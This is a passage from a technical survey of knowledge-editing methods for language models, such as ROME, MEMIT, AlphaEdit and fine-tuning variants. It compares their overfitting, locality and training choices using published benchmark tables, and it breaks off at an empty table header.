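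In Llama 2 7B, ROME and capped fine-tuning scored similarly for stating the new fact (5.4 and 5.1), and both scored well below the unedited model for keeping other facts about the subject (1.9 and 2.1, against 3.5). The articles went off topic more after fine-tuning. In GPT-J, the articles stated the new fact more often after ROME than after fine-tuning, but they lost more of the other facts and read less naturally.

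Rosati and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT cause more factual drift than other methods, but the Llama 2 ratings show no clear difference in drift between ROME and fine-tuning. Some of the drift was extensive. In one case, changing the actress Jeanne Moreau's birthplace to Poland also made her teacher Polish. Scores on the short tests are a poor predictor of such problems. They had a correlation of at most 0.17 with how well the articles reflected the edit, and almost none with how well the articles preserved other facts.

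CounterFact also has no prompts about the edited subject for which the new answer would be wrong. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, added some by putting "not" at the end of the edit prompt. For example, after an edit that made English Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, a model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". They applied 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, with nine methods related to MEMIT. On CounterFact, Llama 3 8B edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98.2 per cent of normal prompts and 69.4 per cent of negated ones.

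They describe this as a collapse on all four of their datasets, but on WikiCounterFact, MEMIT gave the new answer to only 6.2 per cent of negated prompts. Their main comparison also omits the unedited model, which might ignore "not" as well. A second test is more convincing. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Qwen2.5 7B produced the new answer for 93.4 per cent of the edit prompts, but when asked whether the new fact was true or false, it gave the right verdict for only 37.3 per cent of the edits. They did not test fine-tuning, so these failures cannot be attributed to the closed-form update.

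### Measuring any change in the output

A locality test can also measure how much an edit changes the model's predictions, without comparing them to right answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, argue for this because the datasets' answers often differ from the model's own. Before any edit, Llama 3 8B's answers matched the dataset's on only 33 per cent of a sample of 2,000 zsRE questions. They propose comparing the predictions before and after the edit by their KL divergence and by the overlap between their most probable next tokens.

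In one test, MEMIT wrote 2,000 facts in a single batch, with $\lambda$, the weight on old memories, set at values from 150 to 1.5 million. On CounterFact, the usual neighbourhood score for Llama 3 8B stayed between 87.1 and 89.7 per cent, but lowering $\lambda$ reduced the share of prompts that kept the same top token from 95.4 to 74.1 per cent. At the standard setting, the usual score was only 1.6 points below the unedited model's, but the top token had changed on 23 per cent of the prompts.

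On zsRE, the usual score rose after editing, from 38.5 per cent to as much as 43.4, although more than half of the top tokens changed at the standard setting. The score is sometimes more sensitive. In GPT-2 XL, it fell on CounterFact from 77.8 to 68.4 per cent over the same range of $\lambda$.

The usual scores were also unreliable for judging which method was more local. Liu and colleagues ranked ten methods on both datasets and compared the rankings, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.28 and −0.09 for the usual scores, and between 0.75 and 0.97 for the new ones. However, the new scores count every change as damage, even a switch from "Ankara" to "the city of Ankara", which changes the model's top token but not the fact.

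None of the ten methods was plain fine-tuning. The closest evidence on single edits comes from Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, who also measured KL divergence. On ordinary neighbourhood prompts, FT-L changed GPT-2 XL's predictions about five times as much as ROME did, but the two methods had nearly equal effects on GPT-J. When the new fact preceded the prompt, ROME changed both models' predictions more than three times as much as FT-L did.

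## Why both kinds of edit overfit to the target answer

ROME and MEMIT use a formula to write a value into the weights, but they find that value by minimising the same loss as fine-tuning, $-\log P(\text{Glasgow})$ after the edit prompt. If the minimisation overfits to "Glasgow", the formula writes the overfitted value into the weights.

Both kinds of edit are likely to overfit because the objective has no natural stopping point. Once "Glasgow" has a probability above 50 per cent, it is the most likely token and the edit has worked. But the loss at 50 per cent is still 0.69, so an optimiser keeps changing the value long after the answer has changed.

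### Edited facts are more probable than learned ones

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, compared the probability of edited facts with that of facts the models had learned in pre-training. They tested MEMIT, EMMET (which extends ROME's exact constraint to batches) and AlphaEdit (a variant of MEMIT that confines the weight change to directions in which the sampled old keys have almost no component). The table gives the average probabilities, in per cent, over 1,000 CounterFact facts edited one at a time.

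| Model | Facts the unedited model recalls | After EMMET | After AlphaEdit | After MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 39 | 98 | 98 | 65 |
| Llama 2 7B | 52 | 92 | 84 | 75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49 | 99 | 75 | 77 |

Edited facts are more probable on average than learned ones, but only EMMET produces probabilities close to 1 in all three models. MEMIT's probabilities are lower, probably because its softer constraint writes only part of the residual for a single fact.

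When asked where Gazi University has its headquarters, the edited model gives the same answer, "Glasgow", whether that answer's probability is 51 or 99 per cent. Gupta and colleagues suspected that the extra probability does damage elsewhere, and tested this by stopping the search sooner. Their rule, most-probable early stopping, ends the search once the target answer is the most probable token after every one of the random passages that the search uses. With this rule, EMMET's edited facts had probabilities of 47 to 61 per cent, close to those of learned facts. Each edit also took 39 to 76 per cent less time.

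They then made 10,000 edits to each model, in batches of 100. With early stopping, efficacy, paraphrase generalisation and locality all improved in seven of the nine combinations of method and model. With AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B, for example, efficacy rose from 72.7 to 88.4 per cent, paraphrase generalisation from 63.4 to 82.1 and locality from 52.9 to 56.5.

A weaker search makes more edits succeed. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to over-optimised edits erasing earlier ones, and the algebra of the closed-form update supports their explanation. A search that stops early usually leaves a shorter residual, which proportionally reduces the disturbance to every other key, including those of previously edited facts.

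Early stopping can also leave an edit too weak. With MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, it lowered the paraphrase score from 79.9 to 73.7 per cent and efficacy from 94.0 to 91.4, while raising the neighbourhood score from 57.9 to 61.7. In the test of single edits, this combination gave the new facts an average probability of only 14 per cent. The stopping rule guarantees that the target answer is the most probable one during the search, but MEMIT then writes only part of the residual, which may not be enough to keep that answer the most probable.

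### Questions for which the target answer is wrong

If the edit has taught the model to produce "Glasgow" too readily, "Glasgow" should also appear in answers to other questions. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, built EVOKE, a benchmark of 1,489 edits, to measure this. Two of its six tests check that the edit has worked, and the other four use related questions for which the target answer is wrong. In the record below, the edit changes the musician Spike Hughes's place of origin from London to Philadelphia.

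| Test | Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | Spike Hughes originates from | Philadelphia |
| Paraphrase | Spike Hughes is native to | Philadelphia |
| Same subject | The profession of Spike Hughes is | musician |
| Same relation | Max Mosley originates from | London |
| Multi-hop | What famous food is associated with the city where Spike Hughes originates from? | cheesesteaks |
| New fact in front | Spike Hughes originates from Philadelphia. Max Mosley originates from | London |

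The simplest measure is the average probability of the target answer on the last four tests, which should be close to zero. Zhang and colleagues also report an "Editing Overfit Score", the share of prompts on which the right answer is more probable than the target answer. Despite its name, a higher score means less overfitting. They sometimes describe it the other way round, but the formula is clear, and the unedited models score highest.

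The next table gives the average probability of the target answer, in per cent.

| Model | Editor | Same subject | Same relation | Multi-hop | New fact in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | none | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | FT | 2.8 | 12.0 | 4.6 | 23.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 35.4 | 1.0 | 23.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 22.7 | 0.9 | 16.8 | 32.2 |
| GPT-J | none | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
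| GPT-J | FT | unclear | 56.5 | 42.5 | 77.4 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 54.2 | 2.5 | 41.0 | 26.1 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 33.5 | 1.0 | 25.8 | 18.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | none | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 16.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | FT | 9.7 | 23.1 | 27.7 | 51.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 21.8 | 2.1 | 21.7 | 22.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 39.1 | 3.9 | 30.5 | 40.8 |

Some of the published figures for the unclear entry may be in the wrong columns. The target answer has an average probability of 37.5 per cent and the right answer only 0.38 per cent, yet the right answer is listed as more probable on 61.5 per cent of prompts. That is possible only if the model is almost certain of the target answer on some prompts and gives it almost no probability on the rest. These figures also have fewer decimals than most others, which is another possible sign of an error.

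FT's 12.0 per cent on GPT-2 XL also needs some caution, because it matches MEND's figure to two decimal places, at 11.99. But FT clearly did damage, since on the same prompts it reduced the share on which the right answer was ahead from 79.6 to 40.8 per cent.

### The subject or the wording

On GPT-2 XL, ROME mostly spreads the target answer to other questions about the same subject, while FT mostly spreads it to the same question about other subjects. When the question changes but the subject stays the same, the model gives the target answer with a probability of 35.4 per cent after a ROME edit and 2.8 per cent after FT. When the subject changes but the question stays the same, the probability is 1.0 per cent after ROME and 12.0 per cent after FT. Llama 2 7B shows the same pattern.

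This is expected given where each method writes. Every later question about Spike Hughes retrieves the value that ROME attached to his key. ROME's search can produce a value that means "from Philadelphia" or one that makes "Philadelphia" likely whatever the question is. The only safeguard against the second is the penalty for changing the model's predictions on the prompt "Spike Hughes is a". FT also changes the values attached to the keys of words that appear in prompts about other people.

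FT's 2.8 per cent understates the harm it does to other answers about the same subject. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gives the right answers to these questions an average probability of only about 5 per cent, so a small rise in the target answer's probability is often enough to overtake them. The right answer was more probable than the target answer on 85.6 per cent of prompts before editing, 51.3 per cent after FT and 21.8 per cent after ROME.

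The two tests also use different edits. *REACT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that EVOKE has a main part with 1,031 edits and a separate part with 458 edits for the same-subject questions. Comparing two methods on one test is therefore safer than comparing one method's results across both.

An edited model can wrongly give the target answer to multi-hop questions. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, and the model then answers "Steve Jobs" when asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended. On GPT-J, the target answer's average probability on such questions rose from 0.27 per cent before editing to 41.0 per cent after ROME and 42.5 per cent after FT. The right answer also became more probable, rising from 5.2 per cent to 18.0 per cent after ROME and 8.9 per cent after FT. The new fact does affect how the model answers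 these questions, but the target answer is usually more probable than the answer that follows from the fact.

The last test follows CounterFact+, on which ROME did worse than FT-L. Zhang and colleagues also tested FT, which did worse than ROME on two of the three models. On GPT-J, the right answer stayed ahead on 4.6 per cent of prompts after FT and 32.6 per cent after ROME. FT did better on GPT-2 XL, with 23.4 per cent against ROME's 15.2.

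More recent models have the same problem. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, tested MEMIT on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The target answer was more probable than the right one on 70 to 75 per cent of questions about the edited subject, and on 18 to 21 per cent of questions about other subjects. The second range is close to the rate for Zhang and colleagues' unedited models, so nearly all of the overfitting is to the subject.

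Ye and colleagues attribute this overfitting to the objective, which many different edits satisfy equally well. An edit could store the fact that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft, or it could make the model answer "Steve Jobs" whenever Microsoft comes up. Both satisfy the objective perfectly, and writing at the subject's last token allows either.

### Limiting the size of the change

The cap in FT-L reduces overfitting, but mostly by weakening the edit. On GPT-2 XL, it lowers the target answer's probability on same-relation questions from 12.0 to 2.9 per cent, but it also roughly halves the paraphrase score, as it does on CounterFact. Zhang and colleagues varied the cap on each weight from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-4}$ and found that every setting that worked well on paraphrases also overfit severely.

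MEMIT spreads its change over several layers, and it overfits less than ROME on the two GPT models. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the spreading, because MEMIT overfitted less when it edited more layers, though it did slightly worse on paraphrases. But they also changed the limit on the length of the vector MEMIT adds to the hidden state, in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Editing three layers instead of six therefore allowed a vector twice as long, which alone could explain the extra overfitting. On Llama 2 7B, MEMIT overfits more than ROME on all four tests, so spreading the change does not reliably reduce overfitting.

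Writing more facts at once does not help either. Zhang and colleagues ran MEMIT with batches of 1 to 1,000 edits and saw little difference. They point out that a larger batch adds more facts but no more examples of how to use each one.

### Adding training examples

To add such examples, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten paraphrases of each edited fact and ten true statements about the same subject involving other relations, such as "Microsoft is headquartered in Redmond". In one version of MEMIT's search for a value, they replaced the repeated edit prompt with paraphrases, and in another they added five of the true statements.

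Adding paraphrases improved the paraphrase score and made all the other tests worse. This makes sense for an editor that writes to the subject's key, because the paraphrases add only prompts where the subject should lead to the target answer, not prompts where it should lead to something else. Fine-tuning can benefit more from paraphrases because its edits often fail to carry over to new wordings.

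Adding the statements about the subject improved results on all four overfitting tests. With them, the objective now requires the same vector to produce "Glasgow" for one question and the old answers for others. Part of the gain on same-subject questions comes from training on prompts designed to resemble the test, but this does not explain the gains on the other three tests. However, somebody has to find several true facts about every subject, and the editor has to process them.

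### Copying the model's behaviour with the fact in context

A language model can often use a new fact correctly if the prompt contains it. Zhang and colleagues take this behaviour as the target for the edit, in a method they call Learn the Inference. They put "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs" in front of the edit prompt, run the unedited model, and search for a value that makes the edited model behave the same way without the extra sentence. The search minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

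- the difference between the two models' vectors at the subject's last token, in a later layer (30 in GPT-2 XL, 15 in GPT-J);
- the KL divergence between their predictions after the edit prompt;
- the usual output-probability objective.

The KL term is smallest when the edited model gives "Steve Jobs" the same probability as the unedited model does with the fact in context. It grows again if the search raises that probability further.

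With ROME on GPT-J, the method cut the probability of wrongly giving the target answer from 54.2 to 10.2 per cent on same-subject questions and from 41.0 to 11.1 per cent on multi-hop questions. The paraphrase score fell much less, from 99.3 to 96.3 per cent. On GPT-2 XL, the same-subject figure fell from 35.4 to 19.1 per cent, and the paraphrase score from 96.3 to 92.1 per cent. The method did not make the right answers to multi-hop questions more probable. On GPT-J, their average probability fell slightly, from 18.0 to 17.2 per cent.

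Zhang and colleagues removed the first two terms one at a time. Without the KL term on the predictions, the results were close to those of plain ROME. Removing the term at the subject's token hurt the results less.

A simpler explanation is that the usual objective now has less weight. Its weight relative to the KL term was about 2 in GPT-J, 5 in GPT-2 XL and 11 in Llama 2 7B. The target answer's probability on same-subject questions fell by 81, 46 and 34 per cent respectively, so the method helped most where the usual objective had the least weight. Three models are not much evidence, but Ye and colleagues similarly report that a baseline that only adjusts a few of the editor's settings did better than MEMIT with Learn the Inference. The method also depends on the unedited model answering in line with the sentence placed before the prompt, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge may fail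 for models that tend to answer from what they learned in training.

### Restricting the prompts that receive the edit

All these versions of ROME and MEMIT still write at the subject's key. *ALOE* (2026) separates the problem of what to write from the problem of which hidden states should receive it. An edit to someone's birthplace, for example, should affect every rewording of the birthplace question but not the answer about their employer.

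REACT, the method of Zhong and colleagues, addresses the second problem by adding a vector to the model's hidden states only when a trained classifier judges that the prompt concerns the edited fact. It leaves the weights unchanged. On EVOKE's overfitting tests, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B gave the target answer a lower probability with REACT than with the other methods.

After REACT's edits, the right answers had only moderate probabilities, which Zhong and colleagues describe as deliberate caution. A weak edit would also produce moderate probabilities, although REACT's edits did succeed on CounterFact. REACT's drawback is that its classifier and added vectors always have to run with the model, so the model's own weights never contain the new fact.

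### A ceiling on the target's probability

In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) changed the fine-tuning loss. They object that the ordinary loss has no stopping point and does not limit how the probabilities of the other words change relative to each other.

Their loss replaces the output-probability objective with

$$\max\Big(0,\ \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)$$

for each token of the target answer, where $p$ is the token's probability. This term is zero once $p$ reaches the ceiling $\alpha$, which they set to 0.85, so it stops pushing at that point.

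A second term preserves the relative probabilities of all the other tokens. Suppose "Ankara" has a probability of 27 per cent and "Istanbul" 9 per cent before the edit. If the edit raises "Glasgow" to 85 per cent, the other tokens share the remaining 15 per cent. The term is smallest when they keep their old proportions, which gives "Ankara" about 4 per cent and "Istanbul" about 1.4 per cent. A third term preserves the model's predictions at earlier positions in the prompt.

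Jeong and colleagues edited 3,000 CounterFact facts by fine-tuning one matrix and compared their loss with the ordinary loss. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B as percentages. Locality here means that the model keeps the predictions it made before editing.

| Loss | Edit prompts | Paraphrases | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 |
| ceiling only | 99.7 | 61.7 | 2.0 |
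| ceiling and earlier positions | 99.7 | 52.7 | 9.2 |
| ceiling and other tokens | 99.6 | 52.1 | 41.3 |
| all three terms | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 |

The ceiling alone barely improves locality, and nearly all of the gain comes from preserving the other tokens. This is probably because the ordinary loss also lowers the probability of the old answer, which is the right answer to CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts. OVERTONE, a method from *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing* that also targets overfitting, had a locality of only 1.8 per cent in the same test.

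The ceiling matters once the other two terms are in place. Raising it from 0.85 to almost 1 increased the paraphrase score from 47.4 to 62.4 per cent and reduced locality from 44.8 to 19.5. With a ceiling below about 0.4, edits often failed. The user can therefore adjust the ceiling to balance the paraphrase score against locality. On Qwen2.5 7B, the full loss improved both scores compared with the ordinary loss, raising the paraphrase score from 55.2 to 68.1 per cent and locality from 8.1 to 29.5. But in both models, the edits still changed most of the predictions that should have stayed the same.

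The method adds little time to each edit. An edit to Llama 3 8B took 0.37 seconds instead of 0.16, mainly because the method also has to compute the original model's predictions.

### Sparse values

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, reduced interference between closed-form edits without making the target answer much less probable. When MEMIT makes two edits $a$ and $b$ separately, each changes the weights by $\Delta = r v^{\top}$, where $r$ is the residual and $v$ depends only on the keys. The overlap between the two changes is

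$$\langle \Delta_a, \Delta_b\rangle = (r_a^{\top} r_b)(v_a^{\top} v_b)$$

Most work on closed-form editing focuses on the part that depends on the keys. Chen and colleagues instead reduce the overlap between residuals. MEMIT searches for each fact's value separately, without using the other facts. They therefore add a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the residual's entries. This pushes the less useful entries towards zero, and two residuals with fewer large entries are less likely to overlap.

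On Qwen2.5 7B, the penalty cut the average overlap between residuals from 541 to 251. The loss for the target answer rose only from 0.0152 to 0.0161, so the answer's probability stayed at about 98 per cent. After 2,000 CounterFact edits in one batch, the penalty raised the share of locality prompts that kept their most probable token from 41.9 to 70.0 per cent. The share of paraphrases for which the model wrote the new answer also rose slightly, from 70.4 to 71.7 per cent. On GPT-2 XL, the same locality measure improved only from 62.9 to 67.1 per cent.

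An edit can therefore make the target answer nearly certain with much less damage to other subjects, at least in Qwen2.5 7B. The penalty's strength needs tuning, and Chen and colleagues tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters. Like Jeong and colleagues, they measured locality mainly on CounterFact and zsRE, so neither result shows whether the edited model would still answer "Glasgow" when asked who founded Gazi University.

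## How much of fine-tuning's failure came from how it was run

A poor choice of loss can make fine-tuning look bad, and so can a poor choice of training examples, of the order in which to work through many edits, or of the layer to change. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning's reported failure came from such choices and not from fine-tuning itself. Yang (2026) made the same argument in a talk with the same title.

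### Which answer tokens the loss covers

When an answer has several tokens, as "Horacio Coppola" does, ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to predict each one from the prompt and the answer tokens before it. According to *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), the common implementation of FT-L instead trains the model to make every answer token likely at a single position, the end of the prompt.

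Raising one token's probability then limits the others, because together they cannot exceed 1. For an answer with $m$ different tokens, the average loss is at least $\log m$, which it reaches when each token has a probability of $1/m$. With two tokens that minimum is 0.69, far above the 0.03 at which Meng and colleagues stop training, and the model is then as likely to begin with "Coppola" as with "Horacio". Yang and colleagues describe FT-L differently, as training only on the answer's last token, but that loss is also wrong for longer answers because it doesn't train the model to begin with "Horacio".

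FT-M applies the ordinary loss to the whole answer but not to the prompt. The developers of EasyEdit, a toolkit that many comparisons of editors use, added it in March 2024. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* compared the two losses on Llama 2 7B Chat, training the same layer with each. In the table, locality is the percentage of other questions for which the model kept its original answer.

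| Dataset | Efficacy: FT-L | Efficacy: FT-M | Locality: FT-L | Locality: FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 53.9 | 100.0 | 73.4 | 89.8 |
| WikiData, recent facts | 55.8 | 100.0 | 43.7 | 64.3 |
| WikiData, false facts | 45.2 | 100.0 | 50.5 | 76.8 |

FT-M does better on both measures in every row. It also beats ROME, which had 96.8 per cent efficacy and 53.7 per cent locality on zsRE. But *The Mirage of Model Editing* reported 94.6 per cent locality for ROME on the same dataset with a Llama 2 model, so the comparison between the two losses is more trustworthy than the comparison with ROME.

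The two losses are identical when the answer is a single token. Jeong and colleagues counted the tokens in 3,000 target answers from each dataset and found that 77.1 per cent of the zsRE answers had more than one token, compared with only 1.3 per cent of the CounterFact answers. The loss therefore cannot explain why FT-L did so badly on CounterFact's paraphrases in 2022. The cap on weight changes is a more likely reason.

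Later results for FT-L should be read with care for two reasons. First, its efficacy was below 1 per cent on both datasets and all three models in the tests by Yang and colleagues, who had added an end-of-text token to every answer so that the edited models would stop after answering. If FT-L trains only on the last token, its only target was the end-of-text token, not "Glasgow". Second, the name has changed meaning. Jeong and colleagues ran EasyEdit's FT-L without any cap, so in their results "FT-L" refers only to the loss.

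Poor settings also made fine-tuning look worse than it is at editing long answers. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (Xiong, Tan and Chen, 2025) tested edits whose target is a passage of free text. An earlier study had reported that after FT-L, the output of Llama 3 8B had a word overlap with the target text of 11.4 out of 100, lower than the unedited model's 23.7. Xiong and colleagues varied the loss, the layers, the type of weights and whether they used the model's chat format, and their best combination scored 100.0. On paraphrased questions it scored 97.1, against 77.6 for AnyEdit, which splits long answers into chunks. AnyEdit preserved unrelated answers better, with an overlap of 60.2 against 50.0.

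### Adding paraphrases and facts to keep

Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, added paraphrases and facts to keep, which the output-probability objective leaves out, as extra training examples. If $E$ is the set of edits, $P$ a set of reworded edits and $R$ a set of facts that should stay the same, they minimise

$$-\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,E\cup P\cup R} \log P_\theta(y\mid x)$$

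where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ its answer. For each edit, they made 15 "paraphrases" by putting random text from the unedited model in front of the prompt, and added 20 random facts from the dataset's training portion. With 10,000 edits, this gives 360,000 examples. They trained GPT-J on them in about two hours on eight GPUs, mostly using LoRA, which trains small low-rank matrices added to the model's weights. The table shows their CounterFact results in per cent, with the harmonic mean of the three tests as the score.

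| Training | Edit prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbourhood prompts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole sentences, including the prompt | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 52.8 |
| answers only | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 | 54.3 |
| with paraphrases | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 | 63.7 |
| with paraphrases and random facts | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 | 86.5 |
| the same, training only layers 3 to 5, without LoRA | 98.8 | 96.8 | 80.2 | 91.1 |
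| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |

Each addition mainly improves the test it was meant for. The paraphrases add 30 points on reworded prompts, and the random facts add 34 on neighbourhood prompts. Together they bring fine-tuning level with MEMIT, and training only three layers puts it ahead of MEMIT.

The small matrix example shows why training on facts that should stay the same can replace MEMIT's statistics. Gradient descent on Gazi University alone also changed the answer for AnadoluJet. If we add AnadoluJet to the training set with its old output of 1, the only weights that give −1 for $(3,1)$ and 1 for $(3,-1)$ are $(0,-1)$, so gradient descent must end there. The total change is $(-1/3,-1)$, the same as the closed form computed from $C$. Plain fine-tuning lacks the information about other keys that ROME and MEMIT get from Wikipedia text.

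Gangadhar and Stratos removed any random fact that the evaluation uses, but the rest still resemble the test because they come from CounterFact and share its relations and style. Outside that style, the edited model's writing was repetitive. Its fluency score, which falls when text repeats, was 352, compared with 622 before editing and 620 after MEMIT. Adding ordinary Wikipedia text to the training, with a tenth of the weight, brought fluency back to 609 and lowered the overall score only to 84.8. But the model scored just 29.2 on how well its writing fits the new facts, about the same as the unedited model's 29.4 and below MEMIT's 40.1. The edited model completed prompts with the new answers but didn't use them much in longer text.

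Gangadhar and Stratos also made single edits to GPT-2 XL, where no other edit can interfere. They added the 15 most similar facts to the training data instead of random ones. The neighbourhood score was 69.0 per cent, compared with 40.4 for FT in 2022, so most of the damage FT did to neighbours came from training without such examples. ROME still scored higher on all three tests, by 9 points on paraphrases and 6 on neighbourhood prompts, but fine-tuning scored higher on zsRE.

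In 2026, Park and Jo made 500 CounterFact edits to a masked diffusion model and found the older pattern again. They limited fine-tuning's side effects until it preserved other facts about as well as a version of MEMIT did. Fine-tuning's edits succeeded on the edit prompt but generalized to paraphrases much less well than MEMIT's, so limiting side effects evidently does not replace training on varied prompts.

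### One edit at a time, or all of them in rounds

Yang and colleagues found that when fine-tuning editors have many facts to edit, they usually train on one until the model has learned it, then move to the next and never return. The researchers call this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, passing over the whole set many times and making a small change for each example on every pass.

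In the small example, a single pass of depth-first training on the same two facts fails, even though weights that satisfy both exist. Training on Gazi University first takes its output to −1. Training on AnadoluJet then restores AnadoluJet's output to 1, but moves Gazi University's back to 0.28, which means "Ankara" again. Gazi University's output is −0.18 after a second round and −0.48 after a third, and it approaches −1 with further rounds.

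Yang and colleagues tested both orders with 1,000 edits and a batch size of 1. The model wrote its own answers. The table gives the results for FT-M in per cent. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, translation, sentiment, general knowledge and exam questions.

| Dataset | Model | Efficacy: depth-first | Efficacy: breadth-first | Paraphrases: depth-first | Paraphrases: breadth-first | General ability: depth-first | General ability: breadth-first |
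|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | Llama 3 8B | 75.3 | 99.7 | 67.2 | 91.8 | 28.3 | 39.3 |
| zsRE | Mistral 7B | 41.1 | 100.0 | 24.6 | 83.5 | 18.1 | 15.6 |
| zsRE | Qwen2.5 7B | 58.7 | 99.8 | 34.6 | 77.6 | 25.4 | 34.3 |
| CounterFact | Llama 3 8B | 80.0 | 99.9 | 52.6 | 75.1 | 29.9 | 30.9 |
| CounterFact | Mistral 7B | 59.7 | 99.9 | 25.6 | 59.1 | 16.9 | 20.5 |
| CounterFact | Qwen2.5 7B | 67.7 | 99.9 | 25.6 | 35.4 | 32.6 | 33.2 |

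The order of training strongly affects whether edits survive. Yang and colleagues divided the 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B into five groups. After depth-first training, the model still gave the new answer for 96 per cent of the last group but only 51 per cent of the first, with the other groups in between. After five breadth-first passes, it did so for at least 97 per cent of every group. This is good evidence that later edits had overwritten earlier ones in depth-first training.

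Depth-first training sometimes keeps edits for longer than this. When Jeong and colleagues ran FT-M one edit at a time on Qwen2.5 7B, its efficacy was still nearly perfect after 1,000 CounterFact edits but below 1 per cent after 3,000. They trained the model's last layer and scored the answers differently, so the two results need not conflict. By 1,000 edits, however, the model's general ability had already fallen from 54.8 to 15.3 per cent.

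Changing the order alone does little for general ability. The three models in the table scored 57.3, 44.8 and 58.5 per cent before editing, and breadth-first training with one example at a time still leaves them far below that. Larger batches prevented most of this damage, but made the edits somewhat less reliable on paraphrases. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to steadier gradients, because averaging over many examples cancels some of their individual quirks. Larger batches also mean fewer updates. Over 25 passes through 3,000 edits, batches of 100 take 750 steps instead of the 75,000 needed with one example at a time. Adam's steps are roughly the same size whatever the gradient, so the improvement may simply come from the weights moving less.

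### Which layer to train

Many fine-tuning baselines trained the layer that had been chosen for ROME using causal tracing. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing helps in choosing which layer to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one, and edited it at several layers. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should work best in the layers where the trace for that fact is strongest.

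A stronger causal trace at a layer did not mean that editing there worked better. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger trace (a correlation of −0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in ROME's success on the edit prompt, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8 per cent. For capped fine-tuning of one layer, the figure rose from 75.6 to 75.8 per cent.

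ROME achieved more than 96 per cent of the possible gain in probability at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from the last layer, so the 94.7 per cent doesn't show that ROME is very sensitive to the layer in general, and there is little left for tracing to explain. Paraphrases are a better test because the results vary more. There the layer explained 27.9 per cent of the variation for ROME, and tracing added only 2.4 points.

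Hase and colleagues also tried editing tasks closer to the tracing experiment. Tracing explained the most when they added noise to the subject and fine-tuned the model to give the correct answer anyway, but even then it explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Their evidence comes from short English prompts and two fairly small models.

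The search by Yang and colleagues supports this. They tested 160 places in Llama 3 8B by separately training five sets of weights in each of its 32 layers: the whole layer, all its attention weights, the whole MLP, and two individual MLP matrices, including the second, $W_{proj}$. They ran the same kind of search in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. With 1,000 zsRE edits, efficacy was almost perfect in nearly every place.

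Edits to early layers, around 3 to 8, had the highest paraphrase accuracy, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. Training a whole layer or MLP also helped with paraphrases, but training a single MLP matrix preserved general ability better, especially in later layers. Yang and colleagues prioritized general ability, reasoning that extra training examples could improve paraphrase accuracy afterwards. They chose $W_{proj}$ in layer 22 for Llama 3 8B and in layer 6 for Qwen2.5 7B, and the whole of layer 23 for Mistral 7B.

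Training a well-chosen layer also helps fine-tuning that already has the right data, as the results for layers 3 to 5 of GPT-J show. But in that experiment, choosing the layers without adding examples gave a neighbourhood score of only 47.4 per cent, so the choice of layers could not make up for the missing facts.

### LocFT-BF against MEMIT and AlphaEdit

Yang and colleagues call their combined method LocFT-BF, for localised fine-tuning with a breadth-first pipeline. It uses the whole-answer loss, batches of edits, repeated passes and the chosen layer, but adds no paraphrases or facts to preserve. They compared it with other editors on 3,000 edits per dataset, again letting the models write their own answers. All the methods included the end-of-text token in training. The table gives the percentages of correct answers.

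| Dataset | Model | Edited question: MEMIT | Edited question: AlphaEdit | Edited question: LocFT-BF | Paraphrase: MEMIT | Paraphrase: AlphaEdit | Paraphrase: LocFT-BF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
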